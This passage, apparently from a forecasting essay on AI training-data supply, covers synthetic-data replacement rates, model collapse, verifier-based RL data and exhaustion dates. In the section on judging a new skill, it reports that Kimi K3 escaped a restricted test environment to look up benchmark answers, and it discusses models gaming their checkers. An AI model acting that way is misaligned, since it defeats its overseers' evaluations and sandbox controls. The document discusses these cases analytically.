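| Roberts and colleagues, 5-billion-token source | 7 million tokens of examples | Total compute, except for training the rewriter | Better than repetition, with no fresh-text comparison |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 3.7 billion synthetic tokens made by simple rewriting were worth another 96 million real tokens, a rate of 0.026 real tokens per synthetic token. SynPro's rate was almost 40 times higher for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. That model started with 2.2 billion real tokens, trained on 56.8 billion tokens in total, and matched a model trained on 57.4 billion fresh tokens.

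The rates differ partly because their baselines do. Kim and colleagues compared their method with well-tuned repetition, so their rate includes only the gain beyond that. SynPro's rate compares everything after the first pass, including repeated real text, with fresh text. Kim and colleagues also made 32 rewrites of each document, and the last few added little.

The difference in scoring probably matters more. Kim and colleagues measured how well the model predicted ordinary web pages, while SynPro's rate comes from nine multiple-choice tests. SynPro also turns documents into questions and answers, which may prepare a model for such tests better than ordinary web pages. At 1.1 billion parameters, a model trained with SynPro scored 45.9% on a test of common-sense questions, against 40.6% for one trained on fresh text. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing endings, it scored 49.2% against 52.6%.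 So on average generated text appeared fully equivalent to fresh text, although it was better for one skill and worse for another.

*BeyondWeb* contains further evidence that format matters. DatologyAI estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, even though people mostly use language models through chat. Its rewriting method scored 50.4% in the 20-billion-token experiment, more than 4 points above fresh web text. A replacement rate has little meaning here, because no amount of fresh web text in the experiment produced that score. The method improved the training data, but that doesn't mean each generated token supplied more than a token's worth of new information.

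The quality of the source pages also affects how much rewriting helps. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds real ones needed only a fifth to a tenth as many training tokens as real pages alone to reach the same loss. But the real pages came from unfiltered Common Crawl, and careful filtering might have achieved some of that gain. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting pages from DCLM, another filtered web collection, helped less than rewriting their usual educational pages.

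The Meta experiments also show why the test should include a model trained on generated text alone. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on real pages, and models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. A forecaster can't assume that replacing the remaining 70% of real text would help as much as replacing the first 30%.

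Researchers have measured large gains from generated text in some narrow fields. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how pairs and triplets of them were connected. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every real one. After training on the generated tokens, Llama 3 8B answered questions about the original texts without access to them. The training gave it 80% of the accuracy gain that access to the texts would have given.

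Simple paraphrases of the same texts soon stopped helping. A model may need to encounter a fact in many contexts before it can use that fact, and paraphrases provide only one. In this case, generated text made existing facts easier to learn, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could replace books that nobody has written yet.

Even with a strong generator, adding more synthetic text eventually helps less. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's SynthLLM project, which turned web documents about maths into training material. According to Roberts and colleagues, the generator had 123 billion parameters, and the benefit levelled off at around 300 billion synthetic tokens. The models trained in the experiment had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones needed fewer tokens to reach that point.

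### Contamination and scale

Contamination can distort the test in two ways. A generator that saw the test questions during its own training may reproduce them in the generated text, which raises the score without reducing the need for real text. The text treated as real may also include text that models wrote. Roberts and colleagues tried to limit this by using only web pages archived before 2023, a cutoff soon after ChatGPT's release. Using later pages would make it harder to tell how much the generated text added.

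Whether the gains fade as models grow is harder to determine. Qin and colleagues fitted a formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. It sets a ceiling R* on how much extra text can be worth, as a multiple of the source:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

D is the number of real tokens, N is the number of parameters, and K, ρ and σ are constants fitted separately for repetition and paraphrasing. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as the amount of real text per parameter increases. At 20 tokens per parameter, the published constants imply that paraphrases of a source can add at most 0.7 times its value for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion. The limits for repetition are 4 times and 1.5 times.

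Taken literally, this means paraphrasing is almost useless for large models. Roberts and colleagues' results are evidence against that, because their 22-billion-parameter model gained from rewrites by SmolLM2, the same model that wrote Qin and colleagues' paraphrases. But the larger model also had plenty of fresh text, and much of its gain came from what SmolLM2 had learned about code. A better test would train a large model on a limited source and on rewrites by a model trained only on that source.

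Small errors in a fitted formula can also produce large errors in the replacement rate. When extra text hardly lowers the loss, very different amounts of text give almost the same loss. Chai and Xiong found that an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte in the loss could then shift the estimated amount of text substantially. When they directly compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, the value of repeated text rose with the number of training tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues had inferred that it fell.

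In the SynPro experiments, the benefit over repetition grew or shrank with model size, depending on the measure. As models grew from 400 million to 2 billion parameters, each with a tenth of the usual compute-optimal amount of real text, SynPro's effective token count fell from 5.2 to 3.4 times that of repetition. But SynPro closed a larger share of the gap between repetition and fresh text, up from 79% to 124%. The smallest model also trained on 60 tokens for every real one, and the largest on about 17, so these results can't separate the effect of model size from that of stretching the real text further.

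Other evidence is similarly mixed. In the Meta experiments, larger models tolerated a smaller share of synthetic text, and the advantage of adding generated textbooks shrank. But Kim and colleagues found that a larger student model gained more from the same generator. The evidence does not yet justify assuming that replacement rates either hold steady or fall to zero in the largest models.

### Model collapse

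Model collapse is a decline in quality that can occur when models train over many rounds on the output of earlier models. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Shumailov and colleagues formalised the idea in 2023. Their main finding was that rare material disappears first.

Suppose one page in a thousand describes a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the disease. In that case, a model trained only on those pages cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any later model trained only on the previous model's output. Real models also make errors, which later models can copy and add to.

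This example assumes that each round of generated text replaces everything before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examines what happens if developers keep the old data and add to it. In a simple linear model, the researchers proved that error grows without limit when new data replace the old. When real and synthetic data accumulate, the error stays below a fairly small constant, however many rounds there are. If developers use only synthetic data but generate more of it in each round, error still grows without limit, but much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

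*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes a 2024 study by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. They argued that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the different meanings of model collapse, argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to avoid collapse in some models, but isn't necessary. If data accumulate, the real share can fall towards zero while the error remains bounded.

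These disagreements partly reflect different definitions of collapse. Some researchers use the term only when error grows without limit over many rounds of training, while others use it for any lasting disadvantage compared with training on real data. A developer could face a lasting disadvantage and still find generated text worthwhile, because comparable real text might not exist.

The Meta experiments tested a single round of generation at a larger scale than most earlier work. Adding rewritten pages did no harm with up to 200 billion training tokens, and the fitted curves predicted a lower final loss than with Common Crawl alone. But generated textbooks produced the higher losses that collapse theories predict, especially with little training data. Text based on real documents therefore seems safer than text that a model writes mostly from memory.

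Even one round of rewriting can narrow the range of the text. SynPro grouped 500 documents by topic and style. Before the generator was trained for faithfulness, only 42% of its rewrites stayed in the same group as the original. After that training, 99% did, although the rewrites were still somewhat more predictable than human text. Average scores could easily miss such narrowing, so a substitution test should also measure performance on rare subjects.

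Later work has largely established that synthetic data doesn't inevitably cause collapse, and that discarding the real data is much riskier than keeping it. It is still unclear what happens over many rounds in very large models. Forecasters can reasonably assume that developers will keep their real text, and have little reason to expect synthetic data to stop working altogether.

### Applying a measured rate elsewhere

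A replacement rate applies most directly to the kind of source, generator and test used to measure it, with a similar amount of generated text per real token. Applying it when any of these differs requires a separate assumption. For example, a rate of one third at three generated tokens per real token doesn't imply that 300 generated tokens per real token would make the source worth 101 times its size, because the later tokens may add almost nothing.

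There is some support for extrapolating to larger training runs. Roberts and colleagues fitted their law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations and predicted the loss of a run with 33 times more compute, at 10^22, to within 1.1%, with the same source and rewriter. But the longest run in these experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, used only about a thirtieth of the compute used for Chinchilla in 2022. The leading models of 2026 are much further beyond the tested range.

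For general web text, a cautious forecaster could assume that rewriting makes a source worth about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as well-tuned repetition does, the range Kim and colleagues measured. A more optimistic forecaster could use SynPro's factor of 3 to 5, particularly for forecasts about question answering. For the largest models, a pessimistic forecaster should allow for the possibility that rewriting is no better than repetition, as Qin and colleagues' formula predicts. These scenarios don't form a confidence interval, because the experiments behind them measured different things.

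None of these figures should be applied to a specialised field without a new test. A company with 20,000 lift repair records could set aside 2,000 for scoring, generate text from 9,000, and keep the other 9,000 as fresh records for comparison. If the generated text improves the diagnosis of common faults as much as the fresh records do, the company may need fewer records of those faults. But if it doesn't improve the diagnosis of faults that appear only in the fresh records, engineers will still have to record those faults.

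## Judging whether data for skills can be generated

Data for a skill, such as repairing software or proving theorems, consists mostly of tasks, attempts and scores. A model can make its own attempts, so it may be able to generate much of this data itself. Whether it can depends on how often its attempts succeed, whether there is a way to identify the successes, and where the tasks come from.

### How a checker produces training data

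A model that solves hard maths problems on only 2% of its attempts can still produce training data in which every answer is right. The model makes many attempts at each problem and trains only on those that pass a checker, as in the STaR method. This training makes correct solutions more common. The developer then drops the problems that have become easy, adds harder ones and repeats the process. In each round, the training data are better than the model's usual output.

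If p is the success rate, one correct solution takes 1/p attempts on average. The table uses an assumed cost of one cent per attempt, slightly more than Bralin and Rebello projected for textbook physics.

| | 2% success rate | 0.01% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per correct solution | 50 | 10,000 |
| Cost per correct solution | 50 cents | $100 |
| Cost of 10,000 correct solutions | $5,000 | $1 million |
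| Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | 73% | 0.6% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are right, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones | 67% | 1% |

A leading laboratory could afford to spend a million dollars on a valuable skill, and it might have to do so only once. If training on the first 10,000 solutions raised the success rate to 2%, the next 10,000 would cost $5,000.

The checker's mistakes are harder to deal with. At a 0.01% success rate, a million attempts contain about 100 correct solutions. A checker that passes 1% of wrong answers would also let through about 10,000 wrong ones. Learning from very rare successes therefore requires an almost perfect checker. Proof verifiers come close, but the tests that accompany most software do not.

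The price of an attempt also varies widely. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. At $500 per experiment, a success costs $25,000 at the 2% success rate and $5 million at the 0.01% rate.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

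advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 2% success rate, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one success. At 0.01%, about one group in 625 does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems the model could learn most from are therefore the least likely to produce any training signal.

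### The pass@k dispute

If a model can learn only from its own successes, its abilities before reinforcement learning might limit what it can learn this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this was true of the methods then in use. The paper compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

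The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model more reliably find solutions it already had, but lose some rarer ones. Distillation from a stronger teacher model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts.

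This result soon influenced forecasts. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, noted that base models still failed at many important tasks after 400 attempts. It argued that a limit set by base models would be "crippling" for this kind of training.

One objection is that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that training helped at every number of attempts.

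Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training added some reasoning ability, but the model gained more from learning to format answers properly.

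Other experiments have produced abilities that the base model did not show even after many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on a video game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions. On one family of problems, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there was no success to reward.

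Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. But when they used it as a warm-up and then went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model improved, because partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough to learn from. The model still solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to almost 100%.

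In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) watched the new abilities form. They trained a small model to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, then gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within its output limit. For example, one rule turned "ae" into "c" and another turned "bc" into "a", and the model learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems in 16.

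Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested the simpler method of keeping successful attempts and training on them. The model improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning, but then stalled. The checker tested only the final letter, so an attempt could break a rule along the way and still pass, and training on such attempts taught the model to repeat the illegal steps. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided this because illegal steps were more common in failed attempts at the same problems.

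The results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differed in what they could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes how often a model produces a complete solution from how well it performs each part of the task separately. If the model already produces some complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make it do so reliably. If it can perform every part but never combines them correctly, it may need a few worked examples or partial credit first. If it can't perform some of the parts, it needs data that teach them.

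In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some models could reliably perform every part of a task but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Reinforcement learning worked once the models had seen a modest number of examples showing how to combine the parts. Cai and colleagues got a similar result with 20 worked examples in each of three rounds, chosen from problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the examples came from a separate teacher, so the model did not generate everything it needed.

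*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were difficult but within reach. These studies mostly used small models and artificial tasks. They show that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that a base model doesn't find in a thousand attempts, but not how often this happens in the largest models.

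The mathematical results of 2026 are much bigger. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

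Models can therefore produce correct proofs of results that no mathematician had published. But we cannot tell from a proof whether reinforcement learning created the ability or made an existing one easier to use. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours also make a very large number of attempts.

For a forecast of data supply, that distinction often matters less than the cost of a success. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, but a developer with a good checker can use it to generate training data for $10 per solution at the price assumed above. The base model limits supply only when successes are too rare to afford and neither partial credit nor easier tasks can make them more common.

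### The human-quality ceiling

Much training data for skills still comes from human work. Developers pay experts for demonstrations, or have models rebuild software that people wrote. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson calls the best data developers can get from these sources the human-quality ceiling. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate would fall below it, and one by a future superintelligence would be above it. Filtering and rewriting can bring data closer to the ceiling, but a model has to construct something better than any available example to go beyond it. It might do this by thinking for a long time about each demonstration, or by designing tasks that require better software than anyone has built.

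Davidson expects the need to construct good data to cause a one-time slowdown in AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. Constructing good data is harder than copying it, so each improvement in AI takes longer. But if the extra difficulty lengthens every stage by about the same proportion, it does not change whether each improvement comes faster than the last. For example, suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

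This conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. Let r be the length of each step relative to the previous one without the data problem, and let g be the factor by which the handicap grows between steps. Progress keeps accelerating only if

r × g < 1

In the example, r is 0.5. If the handicap grew by half at every step, the steps would still get shorter, taking 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. If it doubled each time, every step would take 18 months, and if it grew faster still, progress would slow down.

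There are reasons to expect the cost to grow somewhat. Developers will probably pass the ceiling first in subjects with the best checkers, such as mathematics, and later in subjects where good data are harder to recognise, so the early cost would understate the later one. Human experts also become less able to spot mistakes as models surpass them. And if a step depends on a six-month experiment, a more capable model may not be able to shorten it.

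The handicap could also shrink, because better models can write better tests and practice tasks, and cheaper computing lowers the cost of each attempt. Davidson relies partly on the idea that setting a difficult challenge and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That is true of theorem proving, but less clearly so of choosing a research direction or a legal strategy.

Davidson also acknowledges that data in many areas have already been approaching the ceiling. If software progress has not slowed in those areas, passing the ceiling may have little effect. This evidence is useful but limited, because developers run out of human examples to copy only after they pass the ceiling.

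The new proofs show that models can pass the ceiling in mathematics, as AlphaZero did in chess. Both subjects have reliable checkers, so neither case tests Davidson's argument well for subjects that lack them. AlphaZero also never trained on human games, so it doesn't show what happens when a model can no longer learn from human data. Davidson makes a good case that passing the ceiling need not stop progress, but the claim that it will slow progress only once depends on an assumption about later costs, which nobody has measured.

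### What still needs people

Developers have automated much of the work of making RL environments for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public software projects and kept those that fixed a described problem and included tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the pipeline then ran the tests. At least one test had to fail before the fix, and every failing test had to pass afterwards. This left 21,336 usable tasks, or about 5% of the proposed changes.

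Another method, SWE-smith, can create many tasks from one project by adding bugs to working software and keeping only those that make an existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel believe some companies are buying defunct startups for their private code, which would make sense if good projects are scarcer than ways to generate bugs.

Environments where models learn to use websites take more manual work to build. Developers build copies of shopping or food-delivery sites, often for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A laboratory can reuse each copy, and if it does so for a million attempts, a $20,000 copy costs two cents per attempt. Developers can also save the attempts and use them to train later models.

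Specialist work depends more on scarce experts. Doctors, lawyers and financiers design tasks, write model answers and draw up grading rubrics. Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told the publication Transformer that a shortage of such expertise heavily limits the supply of environments. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Designing them takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre said there are "only so many" to hire. He warned that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". Recording experts at work would be cheaper, but the recordings are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods.

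Some work has no clear score. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer, who has to build arguments, judge what matters in a case and win in court. No simple program can grade that. Experts can instead compare finished work, as in OpenAI's GDPval test, where they choose between a model's work and another expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. The drawback of using such judgements as training data is that someone has to make a new one whenever the model produces something new. A second model can be trained to imitate the experts' judgements, but the first model can then learn to exploit the second's mistakes.

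The people who describe this shortage often profit from it. Trajectory Labs and Mechanize, which published the essay by Besiroglu and colleagues, both sell environments. The essay calls expert knowledge the bottleneck to further progress and ends with an advertisement for engineers. The sellers may be right, since they know the work well, but they have a strong incentive to understate how much of it models could soon do.

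Buyers' behavior is better evidence. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, and believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen of them. They put the annual revenue of Surge, which supplies expert contractors, at close to $1 billion. Transformer's figure of billions of dollars a year for outside data is small compared with the tens of billions that AI companies spend on computing. Some people guess that data generation takes around 20% of that computing, which would mean that each company spends billions more internally. So developers are both buying human work and generating data on a large scale.

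The spending shows that expert data were worth their price, but it doesn't show how long they will remain so. In early 2026, people still wrote most rubrics. A few companies were trying to have models write them, and Kourabi and Patel expected this to become more reliable as models improved.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model can sometimes learn a skill from data about related skills, which reduces the need for data on every task. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a relevant comparison. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model because it planned to let anyone download the model and did not want to spread hacking skills. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved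 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The uncut version gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of them, or 83%. Most of the improvement did not depend on the data Moonshot removed. But removing it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so specialist data may have mattered more for the hardest tasks.

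The released model had still been trained on some hacking data. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it uses the same base as K3, and that Moonshot made the cuts later, during mid-training (further training of a pretrained model on selected text) and reinforcement learning. The model therefore probably kept whatever K3's pretraining had taught it about security. Moonshot also left in general programming tasks, which teach many of the skills that hacking requires. The test gave the model a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts, so it did not measure whether the model could find flaws unaided.

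The comparison also measured only what happens without the removed data, so it did not test whether generated data could have replaced them. Moonshot ran the test itself and did not say how much data it had removed. The result still suggests that a skill may not need a large dataset of its own. It gives less reason to expect the same for a skill such as nursing, because no closely related skill has millions of tasks that a computer can check.

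### Questions for judging a new skill

A forecaster can use four questions to judge whether models could generate most of the data for a new skill. Here they are applied to diagnosing faults in lifts:

1. Is there a checker? A simulator can confirm at once that the model has found a fault the programmer put in. In a real building, the check is whether the lift keeps working after the repair, which may take months to find out. The forecaster also needs the model's success rate, the cost of an attempt and the checker's error rate, since rare successes are useless if the checker accepts too many mistakes.

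2. Can the model game the checker? A model rewarded for stopping fault reports might learn to switch off the sensor. This is a practical concern: Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Developers can look for gaming by having engineers inspect a sample of the repairs that passed, especially after the model's score has risen sharply.

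3. Who can set harder tasks? A program can combine two known faults or hide some of the sensor readings. If the model needs to learn about faults that the simulator doesn't include, an engineer has to describe them or someone has to record them on real lifts. The tasks also have to stay within reach, because a model that always fails has nothing to learn from.

4. Does practice transfer? The developer should test the model on real lifts of a kind that it did not practise on. Sun and colleagues found that training carried over well to harder versions of the same problems and to new combinations of familiar skills, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution. A model that has practised on simulated door faults might therefore cope with two faults at once and still fail when the cause is something the simulator leaves out, such as a building that has settled and bent the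 guide rails.

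## Estimating when data becomes the limit

To estimate when data will become the limit, a forecaster needs measurements of generated data, the amount of real data that exists, and the rate at which demand for real data is growing. The best-known forecast combines the last two and leaves out generated data, so it is a useful baseline.

### The standard forecast

Villalobos and colleagues published their forecast in 2022 and revised it in 2024. In the revised version, they estimate when the largest training datasets will be as large as the stock of public human-written text.

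"Will we run out of data?" estimates the amount of text on the indexed web from the number of pages in Google's index. For each of 100 words, it compares the number of results Google reported with how often the word appears in a large sample of web text, which gives a median of about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The paper assumes that this stock grows by 0% to 10% a year.

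They then kept only the text good enough for training, which is 10% to 40% of the total. That leaves about 100 trillion tokens if the true share is near 20%. They also adjusted for training on that text several times, which increases the effective amount of data. The experiments they relied on suggested a gain of 3 to 15 times, but they capped it at 5 because the top of that range would take a wasteful number of passes. A fourfold gain gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, the figure they projected for 2028. A summary by their organisation, Epoch AI, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

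They projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One extrapolated the growth in dataset sizes among about 80 language models, which was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.4-fold. The other started from compute. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, then N = D/20, and substituting this into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

The two methods give nearly the same date. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and if they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years, in 2028. The formula gives 408 trillion tokens for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, a size the forecast also expected in 2028. The forecast's median year for using the whole stock was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032.

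The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of such text came from curated sources such as books and papers, which put the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. It also showed that models could train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate another two to five times. Together these changes increase the estimate by a factor of 10 to 25. With training datasets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that postpones the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the four-year revision.

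Villalobos and colleagues left AI-generated text out of their forecasting model and discussed it separately. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which was not far from the researchers' estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. But in 2024, the only reliable evidence that synthetic data helped came from narrow areas such as maths and coding. The researchers still considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a data shortage, which they thought developers would probably overcome.

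### Dataset sizes since 2024

If the largest datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, they would have reached about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The 2025 figure was too low. Epoch AI's list of dataset sizes shows that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April of that year. The 2026 figure looks too high, at least for developers who publish their figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* gives 28.5 trillion for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nvidia used 25 trillion for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and 20 trillion for the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

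Most of these are sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. N in the formulas above is the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a given token.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 70 billion | 210 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,640 |
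| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 40 billion | 710 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 trillion | 12 billion | 2,080 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 20 trillion | 55 billion | 360 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 3.7 times as much compute as Nemotron 3 Super but used a fifth fewer tokens. Under the square-root rule, it would have used almost twice as many tokens as Super. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which came out on the same day. The larger figure is so inconsistent with the others that it is probably a poor estimate.

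These models are much smaller than the leading ones, whose developers rarely publish dataset sizes, but training compute allows a rough estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for training GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used all of that for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it trained on about 58 trillion tokens, which matches the forecast for 2026. However, some of the compute probably went to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI may have chosen a very different ratio. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^28 operations would come in early 2029, so the forecast's compute projection still looks reasonable.

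Published dataset sizes include a growing share of synthetic tokens. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing a 20-trillion-token mixture, and Trinity Large trained on a 17-trillion-token sample of that mixture. If all the synthetic text went into the mixture, the model trained on about 10 trillion real tokens, probably fewer than Llama 3 did two years earlier. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports 19.7 trillion training tokens, of which 4.5 trillion are synthetic. Demand for real text has therefore grown more slowly than dataset sizes suggest.

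Token counts also depend on the tokeniser. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens. The same data would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers it compares, because Motif 3's tokeniser can merge several words into one token. A 20% difference moves an exhaustion date by less than three months, but it can reverse the ranking of two datasets by token count.

### Tokens per parameter

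The standard forecast assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for Chinchilla. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argued that the best ratio for a modern sparse model could be 12 times as high. Meta had found that about 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3 405B, which used far more compute than Chinchilla. A January 2025 study found that sparse models need more tokens per active parameter than ordinary models do, about three times as many if one parameter in eight is active and six times as many if one in 32 is. Multiplying these by 40 gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

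Replacing the 20 in the formula with r, the ratio of tokens to parameters, gives D = √(rC/6). Nesov expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026, which would need 400 trillion tokens at 240 tokens per parameter. The last column of the table shows how much earlier demand would reach 400 trillion tokens than at a ratio of 20, if demand grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4 × 10^27 operations | Compute at which demand reaches 400 trillion tokens | Change in date |
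|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 trillion | 4.8 × 10^28 | none |
| 40 | 163 trillion | 2.4 × 10^28 | 0.4 years earlier |
| 120 | 283 trillion | 8 × 10^27 | 1.0 years earlier |
| 240 | 400 trillion | 4 × 10^27 | 1.4 years earlier |

Because of the square root, a twelvefold change in the ratio moves the date by less than a year and a half, but that is enough to move it from 2028 to about now. Villalobos and colleagues found the same pattern for overtraining, which means training on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Overtraining by a factor of 5 brought their date forward by a year, and a factor of 100 brought it forward to 2025.

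Nesov compared the 400 trillion tokens with the largest datasets disclosed at the time, which had 36 to 40 trillion. Five passes over those would give up to 200 trillion. The run of 5 × 10^28 operations that Nesov expected in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. That would mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which he thought would probably not work well.

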